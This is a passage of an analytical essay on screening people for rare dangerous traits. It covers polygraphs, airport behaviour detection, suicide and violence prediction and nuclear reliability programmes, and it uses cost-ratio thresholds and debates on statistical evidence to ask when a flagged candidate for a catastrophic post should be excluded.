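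Under pressure from senators and its own staff, the Department of Energy ended general polygraph screening in its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006). Employees in high-risk posts still have their files reviewed every five years. They take a polygraph only if the review raises a question about foreign ties, another agency requires it, a specific incident needs investigating, or they are picked at random. Nobody loses access because of a test result alone. The Department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–07. The rule is still in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

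Testing for cause changes the base rate as well as the number of tests. If, say, 1 in 50 employees with unexplained foreign ties is a serious threat, one who fails a test with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 has about a 6% chance of being a threat, compared with 0.3% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Testing fewer people does not by itself have this effect. The FBI commission claimed that limiting the polygraph to the most sensitive posts would minimise the risk of false positives, but the Council pointed out that this would reduce only the number of false positives. Each innocent person tested would be as likely to fail as before.

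### Deterrence and false reassurance

The Department of Energy kept random polygraph tests because it hoped they would deter people from leaking secrets. Deterrence is the main argument for a test that detects little. Even if the test is inaccurate, an employee who believes it works may decide not to sell documents, and a spy who believes it works may decide not to apply. The Council made the same point about confessions. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to a disconnected machine they believe is a polygraph.

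The Council thought deterrence likely but found strikingly little scientific evidence about it. It judged that random testing probably deters better than testing on a fixed schedule, and that a test everyone is known to pass would deter hardly anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, later workshops held by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office also concluded that the polygraph deters. Critics of the Department's rule replied that a determined spy who expects to pass has no reason to be deterred. Nobody has measured whether the polygraph deters spies, and measuring it would be difficult because there is no record of those who were deterred.

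Deterrence also applies poorly to the panel's problem, because people can't decide not to be callous the way they can decide not to leak a document. At most, a test of malevolence might discourage some callous people from applying, but it might also discourage harmless people who fear a false positive.

The belief that a test works can deter people, but it can also make officials careless. The Council found a widespread view in several agencies that anyone who passes the polygraph is cleared of suspicion, and it feared that those agencies would relax other precautions as a result. With the cut-off that catches a third of spies and flags 2.4% of everyone else, 67% of spies and 97.6% of other people pass. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 0.67 / 0.976, or about 0.7. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 before the test, it is about 1 in 1,450 afterwards. The employee is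 almost certainly harmless, but the test adds very little evidence of that.

### Polygraphs in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has recently used polygraphs heavily to look for people who talk to journalists. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* describes tests on more than two dozen current and former members of the FBI director's security detail, along with other employees, and widespread testing at the Department of Homeland Security. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the Justice Department threatened its own political appointees with tests. Swan, Entous and Haberman reported in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that in the summer of 2026 investigators questioned about 50 officers and civilians at the Pentagon over leaks about munitions shortages in the Iran war.

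Polygraphs are better suited to leak inquiries than to general screening. The questions concern a known event, and few people had access to the information, so the base rate might be 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10,000. But two officials told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaking (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*). With a cut-off like the example test's, about 8 of 49 innocent people should have failed, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 5,000. Unless the officials were mistaken, the examiners must have required a much stronger reaction to fail someone. With such a cut-off, it is quite likely that nobody would fail even if one of the 50 was the leaker.

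Applicants have less protection than employees. A former CIA officer who once oversaw vetting writes in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that agencies have halted clearances because of strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when they had documented no disqualifying conduct. This is one person's account, but it fits the agencies' incentives, because an agency may never find out that it wrongly rejected an applicant, but it has to keep working with the colleagues of an employee it wrongly accused.

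### Watching passengers at airports

Terrorists are much rarer among airline passengers than spies are among employees. After the attacks of 2001, the US Transportation Security Administration trained officers to watch airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers sent passengers who showed enough signs for extra screening, and called the police if the screening raised further concerns.

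GAO's 2010 report on the programme gives results for 2004 to 2008. About 2 billion passengers boarded at the airports involved. Officers referred about 152,000 of them for extra screening and about 14,000 of those to the police, who made 1,083 arrests, or about one for every 140 passengers referred for extra screening. The arrests were for matters such as immigration offences, outstanding warrants, false documents and drugs, and GAO could not tell whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through these airports at least 23 times in total. Those count as misses only if trained officers were watching at the time.

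If 23 is close to the true number, the base rate was about 1 in 90 million boardings. The example test would raise this to about 1 in 17 million for a flagged passenger, and the officers' judgments were probably less accurate than that test. GAO reported again in 2013, when the programme had cost about $900 million. It cited reviews of several hundred studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance or slightly better. In 2017 it reported that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of its 36 behavioural indicators.

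Officials had counted arrests as a sign of success, repeating the confusion over minor confessions at the nuclear laboratories. Catching someone with a false passport is useful, but it doesn't show that the same officer would notice a bomber.

### Predicting suicide and violence

Medicine and criminal justice have better data, because deaths and convictions are recorded whether or not anyone predicted them. Suicide is rare, though not a threat to others, and researchers have tried to predict it on a very large scale.

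*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million people. Most of the models had a respectable accuracy index of at least 0.8. Yet in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so, because the base rate is so low. About 14 in 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year, so someone from the general population flagged by the example test would still have a risk of only about 0.07%.

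Machine learning has not removed the problem. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) and found that about 6% of the people whom algorithms classed as high-risk later died by suicide. This is higher than most of Belsher's figures, but the studies' different patients and lengths of follow-up could explain that. The algorithms also classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low-risk. Under current British clinical guidelines, staff should not use risk scales to predict suicide.

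Violence is much more common in the groups for which courts and hospitals try to predict it. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), Fazel, Singh and colleagues pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people, of whom about 24% offended again over roughly four years. Of the people the tools cleared, 91% did not become violent. The median share of flagged people who became violent was 41%, so more than half of the flags were wrong even with a high base rate.

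A newer tool shows the effect of rarity more clearly. In 2017 Fazel, Wolf and colleagues published a questionnaire for people with severe mental illness, developed and tested on the records of about 75,000 Swedish patients. At one cut-off it flagged 62% of those who committed a violent crime within a year and only 6% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, compared with roughly 2 for the tools in the earlier review. But only 11% of the patients it flagged committed a violent crime, because just over 1% of all the patients did. In a group where 24% became violent, a test with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would be correct for about three quarters of the people it flagged. Its designers present it mainly as a way to identify patients at low risk.

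### Reliability programmes for nuclear personnel

Screening people who handle nuclear weapons is the nearest real equivalent to the panel's task. The US Department of Defense runs a Personnel Reliability Program, and the Department of Energy has a similar one. Both combine background investigations, medical and psychological assessments, and drug tests, and then require supervisors and colleagues to watch for trouble for as long as the person holds the job.

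Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford who studied the safety of nuclear weapons, collected the military's figures for the 1970s and 1980s. At its height the programme covered over 100,000 people, and in most years it removed about 3% to 5% of those enrolled. The grounds for removal included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, poor attitude, mental or physical illness, and contempt for the law.

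These removals are a large number for a screen for rare threats, but the programme mostly looks for common problems such as heavy drinking. A supervisor who finds an airman drunk on duty has also observed the problem directly instead of inferring it from a score, so the predictive value for unreliability could well be high. The share of those removed who would have misused or stolen a weapon must be close to zero, since almost nobody has ever tried. The record also provides little evidence about malevolence, because a cold, self-controlled person with good appraisals gives supervisors nothing to report.

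The next table lists the screens in order of how common their targets are.

| Screen | Target | Base rate | What the flags were worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence tools, 73 samples | Violence by offenders and patients | about 24% (any offence) | 41% became violent |
| Swedish questionnaire | Violent crime within a year | about 1.2% | 11% became violent |
| Suicide models | Death by suicide | well under 1% in most groups | 1% or less died, in most models |
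| Defense Department polygraph, 1999 | Espionage, sabotage, terrorism | unknown, far below 1% | 201 flagged, no confirmed spy reported |
| Airport behaviour detection | Terrorism | perhaps 1 in tens of millions | 152,000 flagged, no known terrorist |

The tests also differ in accuracy, so the table does not isolate the effect of base rates. But accuracy does not explain the order, since the Swedish questionnaire is more accurate than the older violence tools listed above it.

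### Why it is hard to find out whether a screen works

Nobody can calculate sensitivity for the last two rows of the table. To measure it, researchers need people who certainly have the trait, and they have few when the trait is rare. Suppose a test of malevolence catches 8 out of 10 known cases. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the test might miss anywhere from almost none to more than half of the people with the trait.

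To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side, the researchers would need about 250 known cases. If 1 person in 1,000 has the trait, they would have to examine about 250,000 people thoroughly enough to be sure who has it without using the test. They could instead study people already known to be dangerous, but those are the ones who got caught, and a test that detects spies who were caught may not detect those who weren't.

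The false positive rate is easier to measure because harmless people are plentiful. Testing 10,000 of them is enough to estimate a rate of 16% to within about 0.7 percentage points. Showing that a test is good enough for a rare trait still takes many harmless people. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.08%, the limit for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would have to test about 3,700 of them without a single false positive.

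If the panel rejects everyone who fails the test, it also loses evidence about how well the test works, because it never sees what those people would have done in the post. Suppose it screens 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom have the trait, and rejects the 1,664 whom the example test flags. Of the remaining 8,336, only 20 have the trait, and most of those would never do anything terrible. If the panel appoints from this group and years pass without a disaster, it may well credit the test, even though there would probably have been no disaster without it.

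The standard remedy in ordinary hiring is to give applicants the test, hire without looking at their scores, and later compare the scores with what happened. Nobody would knowingly do this for a post that controls a nuclear arsenal, and the outcome of interest is too rare to appear in any follow-up of reasonable length. The polygraph agencies have come closer to such an experiment, since they leave many people with unresolved results in their jobs, but the National Research Council found that the agencies did not collect their data in a form that could be used to measure accuracy.

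Researchers therefore validate tests on whichever groups they can get. The Pentagon's $31 million project to modernise the polygraph is a recent example. According to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), an official said in July that the project's artificial intelligence models had learned mainly from laboratory studies of volunteers. The agency in charge has since said that its current work does not include analysis of voices or facial expressions, but it did not address models that look for deceptive patterns in language. A model that learns from volunteers who risk nothing by lying about a mock theft may do badly on an officer who risks prison by lying about espionage.

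Tests of psychopathy have the same problem when they are validated on prisoners. Prisoners are convenient to study because many have high scores and extensive files, but they differ from candidates for high office in ways that affect both error rates. The dangerous ones have usually been violent or impulsive enough to be convicted, so a test can do well among them by detecting signs that a careful, ambitious person does not show. The harmless comparison group is other prisoners, few of whom have the confidence and charm of a successful politician. A prison study could precisely estimate a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%, and both figures could still be wrong for the panel's candidate.

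## Where should the cut-off lie when a miss could be catastrophic?

Suppose the example test's error rates hold for the panel's candidate, and 1 in 1,000 applicants for her post has the trait. She failed the test, so there is about a 1 in 200 chance that she has it. The panel could ignore a chance that small if she had applied to run a library, but the holder of this post will control a nuclear arsenal or a store of lethal viruses. Whether 1 in 200 is too high depends on how bad it would be to appoint someone with the trait and how bad it would be to reject someone without it.

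### The rule for one candidate

Let P be the probability that the candidate is dangerous, given everything the panel knows. Let C be the cost of a wrong exclusion, meaning how much worse things turn out, for her and for everyone else, if the panel rejects her when she is harmless. Let L be the loss that a right exclusion prevents. Excluding her saves L with probability P and costs C with probability 1 − P, so it is worthwhile when PL is greater than (1 − P)C. Rearranging gives

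P / (1 − P) > C / L

The left side is the odds that she is dangerous. The panel should therefore exclude her when those odds exceed the harm a wrong exclusion causes divided by the harm a correct exclusion prevents. It needs to estimate only this ratio, not the size of each harm. If a correct exclusion prevents 50 times as much harm as a wrong one causes, the panel should exclude anyone whose odds of being dangerous are higher than 1 to 50.

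Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient. In *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues suggest starting from the probability that a patient needs treatment, then asking how much worse a missed treatment would have to be than a needless one to justify treating. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. The odds against her developing symptoms are about 16 to 1, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her when she needs it is at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it isn't, and recommend waiting.

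For the panel's candidate, the odds after a failed test are 5 to 999, so excluding her pays once L is more than about 200 times C. A pass divides the odds by 84/20, or 4.2, so if she had passed they would have been about 1 to 4,200. The panel's best decision then depends on the cost ratio, L divided by C:

| Cost ratio | If she fails | If she passes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | Appoint | Appoint |
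| 200 to 4,200 | Exclude | Appoint |
| Above 4,200 | Exclude | Exclude |

The test affects the decision only in the middle row. These cost ratios are high by medical standards. Nixon and colleagues took a survey in which doctors overestimated the probability of disease, and calculated the cost ratios that would explain the answers if the doctors were really reporting how willing they were to act. The ratios were about 16 for pneumonia, 17 for breast cancer and 21 for coronary artery disease.

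A post with catastrophic power could easily exceed them. L is an average over everyone with the trait, most of whom would never misuse the post. If 1 in 1,000 of them would cause a catastrophe, as in the earlier example, L is a thousandth of the catastrophe's harm, and a cost ratio of 4,200 means the catastrophe is 4.2 million times as bad as a wrong exclusion. A catastrophe that killed 10 million people would exceed that ratio unless one wrong exclusion were as bad as more than two deaths. With these figures, the panel is in the bottom row, where the test result makes no difference.

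### Testing thresholds

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, described the same three zones in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), but they held the harms fixed and varied the probability of disease. Below a "testing threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment threshold", it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two thresholds, where the result determines whether the doctor should treat.

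Suppose the panel considers missing a dangerous candidate 1,000 times as bad as excluding a safe one. It should then exclude anyone whose odds of being dangerous exceed 1 to 1,000. Failing the example test multiplies the odds by 5, so a failure can lead to exclusion only if the odds beforehand are above 1 to 5,000. Passing divides the odds by 4.2, so a pass can prevent exclusion only if the odds beforehand are below about 1 to 240. The panel should use the test if the base rate lies between those limits. Pauker and Kassirer also counted the risks of the test itself, which bring the two limits closer together.

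Accuracy alone therefore doesn't make a test useful. The National Academies, the Council's parent body, give the example of an exercise test that leaves a patient with a 98% probability of disease if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat the patient after either result. Similarly, the example test wouldn't change the decision of a panel with a cost ratio of 50,000, although the probabilities are tiny.

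### Choosing the cut-off

The limits of 200 and 4,200 apply to one setting of the test. If the panel sees the actual score, it can choose a different cut-off to suit the stakes.

Suppose the panel lowers the cut-off slightly, which raises the sensitivity by a small amount Δs and the false positive rate by Δf. With a base rate of p, the expected benefit per applicant is pΔsL and the expected cost is (1 − p)ΔfC. The panel should keep lowering the cut-off as long as the benefit is larger, and stop when the two are equal:

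Δs / Δf = [(1 − p) / p] × [C / L]

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate for every possible cut-off, and Δs/Δf is its slope. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace this condition to 1954 work on detecting electronic signals. They recommend it for every kind of diagnosis and say that few people know or use it.

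The ROC curve is steep at strict cut-offs, where the test flags only the highest scorers, and flattens as the cut-off becomes more lenient and the test flags more harmless people. When a trait is rare, (1 − p)/p is large and the best point is on the steep part, so rarity by itself is a reason for a strict cut-off that flags few people. When a miss does great harm, C/L is small and the best point is on the flat part, which is a reason for a lenient cut-off that flags many. Swets and colleagues give two examples. If both kinds of error are equally bad and a third of people have the condition, the best slope is 2. If half of them have it and being right about those people matters twice as much as being right about the rest, the best slope is 1/2.

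In the panel's case, both considerations are extreme, and they push the cut-off in opposite directions. The table gives the best cut-offs for a test with an accuracy index of 0.9, assuming bell curves of equal width and 10 dangerous people among 10,000 applicants.

| Cost ratio | Best slope | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
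| 10 | 100 | 5% | 0.03% | 3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 36% | 1.5% | 148 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 82% | 18% | 1,820 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 64% | 6,420 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 99.97% | 95% | 9,480 | 0.003 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the harm of a miss offsets the rarity of the trait, and the best cut-off is close to the example test's. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, the panel would turn away 95% of harmless applicants at the best cut-off.

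At a ratio of 10,000, a panel that knew only whether each applicant had passed the example test would have to exclude everyone. If it knew the scores, it could still appoint the 36% who score lowest, among whom about 1 in 24,000 is dangerous. Mungan makes this point about medicine in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds assume a fixed sensitivity and specificity, so they understate the range where testing is worthwhile for tests with graded scores.

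The bottom of the table is right only if hardly any dangerous people get very low scores, and no study has established this. Suppose that 1 dangerous person in 20 can imitate a harmless one perfectly. Even the best possible score then divides the odds of danger by at most 20, to about 1 to 20,000, so no score would be good enough above a cost ratio of 20,000. The National Research Council also noted that people have more incentive to beat a test when a miss would do more damage, so the test is likely to be weakest for the posts where the panel would rely on it most.

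Even if an institution sets a cut-off without weighing the two kinds of error, its choice implies how many times as bad a miss is as a false positive. In its 1999 polygraph screening, the Department of Defense flagged 2.4% of the people it tested. For a test with the laboratory accuracy index of 0.86, the ROC curve has a slope of about 6.4 at that cut-off. If 1 person in 10,000 were a spy, the cut-off would be best for an agency that considered missing a spy about 1,600 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. In that program, being flagged usually meant an interview and a review. An agency that considered a missed spy even worse should have flagged more people, unless it was relying on the test mainly to deter spying.

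### The next candidate carries a risk too

If the panel turns one candidate away, it usually appoints another, who might also be dangerous. The calculation so far has left out this risk. If the replacement is dangerous with probability Q, exclusion reduces the chance of a dangerous appointment by only P − Q. Exclusion is worthwhile when (P − Q)L is greater than (1 − P)C.

| Candidate | Replacement | Exclusion pays if the cost ratio is above |
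|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | Someone who passed | 210 |
| Failed the test | Someone untested | 250 |
| Passed the test | Someone else who passed | No ratio is high enough |

The replacement's risk makes little difference to the case for rejecting a candidate who failed, because it is so much smaller than hers. But if the panel replaces a candidate who passed with someone else who passed, it loses her and leaves the risk unchanged, however terrible a catastrophe would be. So if L is more than 4,200 times C and the panel has only the example test, it cannot solve its problem by rejecting people. It can either appoint someone who passed and accept the risk, or decide that nobody should hold the post.

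If the post stays empty, C includes everything the post was supposed to achieve. Filling it with someone who passed is worthwhile only if appointing a harmless person is worth more than 1/4,200 of the expected loss from appointing a dangerous one. Some posts may meet that condition, since an arsenal that nobody commands could be more dangerous than one with a slightly risky commander. A post that does not meet it should be redesigned so that its holder can do less alone, for instance by storing fewer viruses or by requiring a second person's consent, which the next section covers.

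Redesigning a post also compares well with improving the test. Suppose the cost ratio for an empty post is 42,000, ten times the limit. The panel could bring the post within the limit by cutting the damage a dangerous holder could do by 90%. A better test would achieve the same only if it cut misses from 20% to 2% without flagging more harmless people. The National Research Council described a similar choice at the nuclear weapons laboratories. A commission under John Hamre had recommended management and technical changes that would make spying harder to do and easier to detect. Such changes would reduce the harm from every spy the screening missed, whatever test the laboratories used, and the Council welcomed any policy that made the laboratories less dependent on screening.

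Rejecting a flagged candidate can even raise the risk if the replacement comes from outside the screened pool. Suppose the panel rejects a candidate who has a 1 in 200 chance of having the trait, and a minister gives the post to an untested ally from a circle where 1 person in 100 has it. The rejection has doubled the chance of a dangerous appointment.

### What false positives cost

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best cut-off excludes about 220 harmless people for each dangerous one, so the panel needs a realistic idea of what C includes.

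The most obvious harm is to the person rejected. She loses a post she may have worked toward for decades, and if the reason gets out, she may lose others that depend on trust. The National Research Council thought rejection did much less harm to applicants than to people already in a job. Applicants feel bad and must look elsewhere, while employees also lose the use of skills and knowledge specific to that job. But it added that the difference depends on how specialised the work is, and that rejecting a nuclear physicist harms both sides more than rejecting a baggage screener. The panel's candidate is an applicant, but few other jobs would use her experience.

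The institution loses talent when the test flags harmless candidates. Suppose that the panel has ten harmless finalists, that their ability follows a bell curve, and that failing the test has nothing to do with ability. If the panel appoints the best finalist who passes the example test, the appointee is on average only about 0.1 standard deviations less able than the best of the ten. With the cut-off for a cost ratio of 10,000, which flags 64% of harmless people, the average loss is about 0.7 standard deviations. Both losses are larger if the test tends to flag people who would be good at the job, such as bold but harmless leaders.

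Some people will not apply because they fear failing the test. The Council listed deterred applicants among the dangers to national security, along with the loss of essential staff. If harmless people are more easily deterred than dangerous ones, the base rate among the remaining applicants rises. This effect is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of the test. Choosing someone who passed divides the odds that the appointee is dangerous by 4.2. More than three quarters of the harmless applicants would have to stay away, while every dangerous one still applied, before the appointee was riskier than with no test.

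Althaus and Baumann also warn that a government might falsely brand its political opponents as psychopaths. It might not need to falsify anything. If it gives the example test to 20 harmless rivals, about three will fail, and the chance that at least one will is 97%. The government can then publish only the failures. If the public thinks the test is right 80% of the time, each rival who failed will look almost certainly dangerous. But Althaus and Baumann also point out that without an objective measure, people can dismiss a well-founded warning about a leader as slander. The more people trust a test, the more useful it is both for discrediting harmless rivals and for supporting well-founded warnings.

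The National Research Council called the expected cost of an undetected spy or terrorist the hardest figure to estimate in any such analysis. Many of the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level employees who needed money and naively tried to sell some secrets. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38% were caught at their first attempt. But a few spies did enormous damage, so the average cost depends heavily on a handful of cases. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past cases to base an estimate on.

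For such reasons, the Council advised against deciding on polygraph screening by a formal calculation of costs and benefits. It saw no scientific basis for measuring staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on the same scale. The cost-ratio rule is less demanding than a full calculation because the panel only has to judge whether L is more than 200 times C. Panel members who all put the ratio above 1,000 need not agree on whether it is 2,000 or 4,000. But if their estimates range from 50 to 50,000, they disagree too much about the stakes for the rule to settle the decision.

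### Can an enormous loss justify any number of false positives?

Someone might argue that a catastrophe could kill billions of people, so no number of disappointed candidates could matter in comparison. As L grows, C/L falls toward zero, and under the rule the panel should act on any suspicion. Because of the replacement effect, this argument doesn't show that the panel should reject everyone and keep looking. But the effect doesn't rule out the broader claim that any precaution is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe at all.

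Philosophers have a well-known objection to this kind of reasoning. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he maximises expected value, and the promised reward is so large that he hands the wallet over. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier post *Pascal's Mugging*, which introduced the problem, explains why assigning a low probability isn't enough to avoid this result. Describing a much larger reward takes hardly any more words, so the stakes can grow much faster than their probability shrinks. Similarly, a panel member who wants to block a candidate could describe a worse disaster whenever the others said the chance was too small.

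This problem is hard to avoid without creating another. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

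Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit can trade it for a 99% chance of a vastly larger one, then trade that for 99% of the previous chance of one vastly larger again, and so on. It is timid to refuse one of these trades no matter how much larger the benefit. After accepting a thousand trades, the person has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an enormous benefit and otherwise gets nothing. If each trade leads to a better position, transitivity implies that this final gamble is better than the guaranteed benefit, which is the reckless conclusion.

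A panel could adopt a timid policy and ignore any risk below, say, 1 in a million. The panel would then have no reason to reduce a risk just below that line, however terrible the outcome and however cheap the precaution. The policy would also let small risks add up across many posts.

The usual reply to the mugging objection is that real risks are far more probable than the mugger's promise, so taking them seriously requires no exotic theory. The chance that the panel's flagged candidate has the trait is 1 in 200, and if 1 in 1,000 people with the trait would cause a catastrophe, the chance that she would is about 1 in 200,000. The reply is sound for the 1 in 200 if someone has measured the base rate and the test's error rates. It is weaker for the 1 in 1,000, which is invented, and for the size of the loss, which is largely guesswork. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues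 Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. The panel has similar reason to be careful when a very high cost ratio comes mostly from guesses, because overestimation may be what made it so high.

A better objection to the argument from enormous losses is that excluding good leaders may itself make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that a dangerous person in the post would raise the chance of catastrophe by *a*. Suppose also that wrongly excluding a harmless candidate raises it by *b*, because her replacement is worse at handling accidents and crises. If the catastrophe would cost M, then L is *a*M and C is at least *b*M. Ignoring the smaller costs, the cost ratio is

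L / C = *a*M / *b*M = *a* / *b*

Excluding those who fail the example test reduces the total risk only if *a* is more than 200 times *b*. If *a* is 1 in 1,000, *b* must be below 1 in 200,000. The required ratio is the same whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone, because the size of the catastrophe cancels out.

Nobody can measure the effect of a slightly worse leader that precisely. It could be zero, if the people the test wrongly flags are no better than their replacements. But bolder American presidents have been rated better at handling crises, and a test that counts boldness as a warning sign would tend to exclude people like them. In that case *b* could easily be larger than 1 in 200,000, and strict screening would increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Even an enormous loss therefore doesn't justify an unlimited number of false positives, because wrongly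 excluding some people may make that same loss more likely.

### Is it wrong to bar someone on a probability?

Excluding flagged candidates may be unfair to them even if it reduces the total harm. For each dangerous person the panel stops, about 200 harmless people lose a post because their screening results resemble those of dangerous people.

Legal philosophers have long debated a similar problem about statistical evidence. In Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, there is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay. That should be enough in a civil court, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make him pay. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence must have a suitable causal connection to what this particular person did. David Enoch,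 Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher added in 2012 that such verdicts would give people no reason to obey the law, since a spectator who bought a ticket could still be held liable.

A personality test is better evidence than the rodeo's attendance figures in one respect, because the candidate produced the result herself and would probably have passed if she were harmless. But the probability that she has the trait still depends on how common it is among other people. The result is also evidence about what she is like, not about anything she has done. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, has argued that statistical and individual evidence differ less than they appear to, because even an eyewitness is credible only as a member of a class of witnesses who are usually right. If he is right, the main problem with a test result is that it is weak evidence, since a probability of 0.5% is far below any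 standard that a court would accept.

The debate about dangerous offenders is closer to the panel's case, because it concerns what people might do. Jean Floud and Warren Young, who examined the question for England in 1981, held that everyone has a right to be presumed harmless, and that only those who have already done or attempted serious harm lose it. For those offenders, they thought, the question is how to divide the risk fairly between the offender, who may be detained needlessly, and the people he might hurt. More than half of the people flagged by the violence tools described earlier did not become violent, and many critics think that error rate is too high to justify locking anyone up. The panel's candidate has done nothing wrong, and she is far less likely to be dangerous than the people those tools flagged.

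The main reply is that refusing someone a post is not a punishment, because it leaves her as she was, whereas detention takes away her liberty. Nobody has a right to command a nuclear arsenal. If ten harmless finalists apply for one post, nine will be disappointed with or without a test, some of them because of an interview that predicted little. The cost-ratio rule can account for the difference between refusal and detention, since C is much larger for detention. If the loss at stake were the same, a society could consistently detain people only at odds of 1 to 1 but refuse them posts at odds of 1 to 200, provided it thought detention was 200 times as bad for a harmless person as refusal.

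Althaus and Baumann support a version of this reply with the example of security clearances. Applicants for a top-secret clearance may have to let investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records, which would be unacceptable for a routine job but seems appropriate to the stakes. To the complaint that a test of malevolence would discriminate against people for innate traits, they answer that selection procedures already favour innate traits such as intelligence. However, a clearance investigation looks largely at conduct and connections, and applicants can often answer a suspicion with documents, which they could not do if a test suggested they were callous.

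The reply is also weaker when exclusion goes beyond a single refusal. A permanent ban from all positions of trust, with a public finding that the candidate is dangerous, would be close to a punishment. If the post is elected, a ban also takes a choice away from voters. The panel could avoid some of this by rejecting her without giving a reason, as employers often do, and keeping the test result confidential. That would lower C, which by the panel's own rule justifies a cut-off that wrongly excludes more people. Secrecy would also prevent her from challenging the result and make it harder for others to notice if the panel was using the test against its opponents.

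## What follows if a single missed person is enough?

So far the selection panel has had one post to fill. A country may have hundreds of posts in nuclear forces, laboratories and government whose holders could each do enormous damage, and the small risks that remain in each post add up.

Suppose that 1% of applicants have the trait and that the government appoints only people who pass the example test. With 10,000 applicants, as before, 20 of the 8,336 who pass have the trait, so the test cuts the risk in one post from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 417. Call this remaining risk q. The chance that a given holder does not have the trait is 1 − q, so if the government fills n posts independently, the chance that at least one holder has it is

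1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 posts, the chance that at least one holder has the trait is about 91%. On average, 2.4 of the 1,000 holders have it, compared with 10 if the government tests nobody.

| Posts | Chance that at least one holder has the trait, no test | The same, example test | Sensitivity needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.24% | none |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.4% | about 57% |
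| 100 | 63% | 21% | about 96% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 91% | about 99.6% |

The last column assumes that the test still clears 84% of harmless people. For 1,000 posts, it could miss only about 1 in 230 people with the trait. On the bell-curve model, that requires an accuracy index of about 0.995, compared with 0.9 for the example test. The government could get the same result by keeping the example test and lowering the cut-off, but it would have to turn away about 95% of harmless applicants.

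The risk depends on the number of appointments, not the number of posts. If a government fills each of 100 posts ten times, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 appointees has the trait is again 91%. The base rate among applicants may also be higher than 1%, if people with the trait are more likely to seek power.

The formula makes the strong assumption that every appointment is a separate draw with the same known risk. Suppose instead that the base rate is either 0 or 2%, and nobody knows which, but the two are equally likely. The expected number of holders with the trait is still about 2.4, but the chance of at least one drops to about 50%, because there are either none or probably several. Clustering has a similar effect. If a callous minister fills a dozen posts with callous friends, dangerous appointments come in batches, so a country is more likely to have either none or many.

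Having the trait also doesn't mean that someone will act on it. If 1 in 1,000 people with the trait would use catastrophic power, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 post-holders has the trait and would use the power is about 1% without the test and 0.24% with it. If 1 in 10 would, the figures are 63% and 21%. People without the trait matter more here than they did for a single candidate. If only 1 in 100,000 of them would use the power, they add about 1 percentage point to the risk across 1,000 posts, and even a perfectly accurate test of malevolence would not reduce that. In the first case, this is four times the 0.24% risk that remains from people with the trait after testing.

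### Who gets missed

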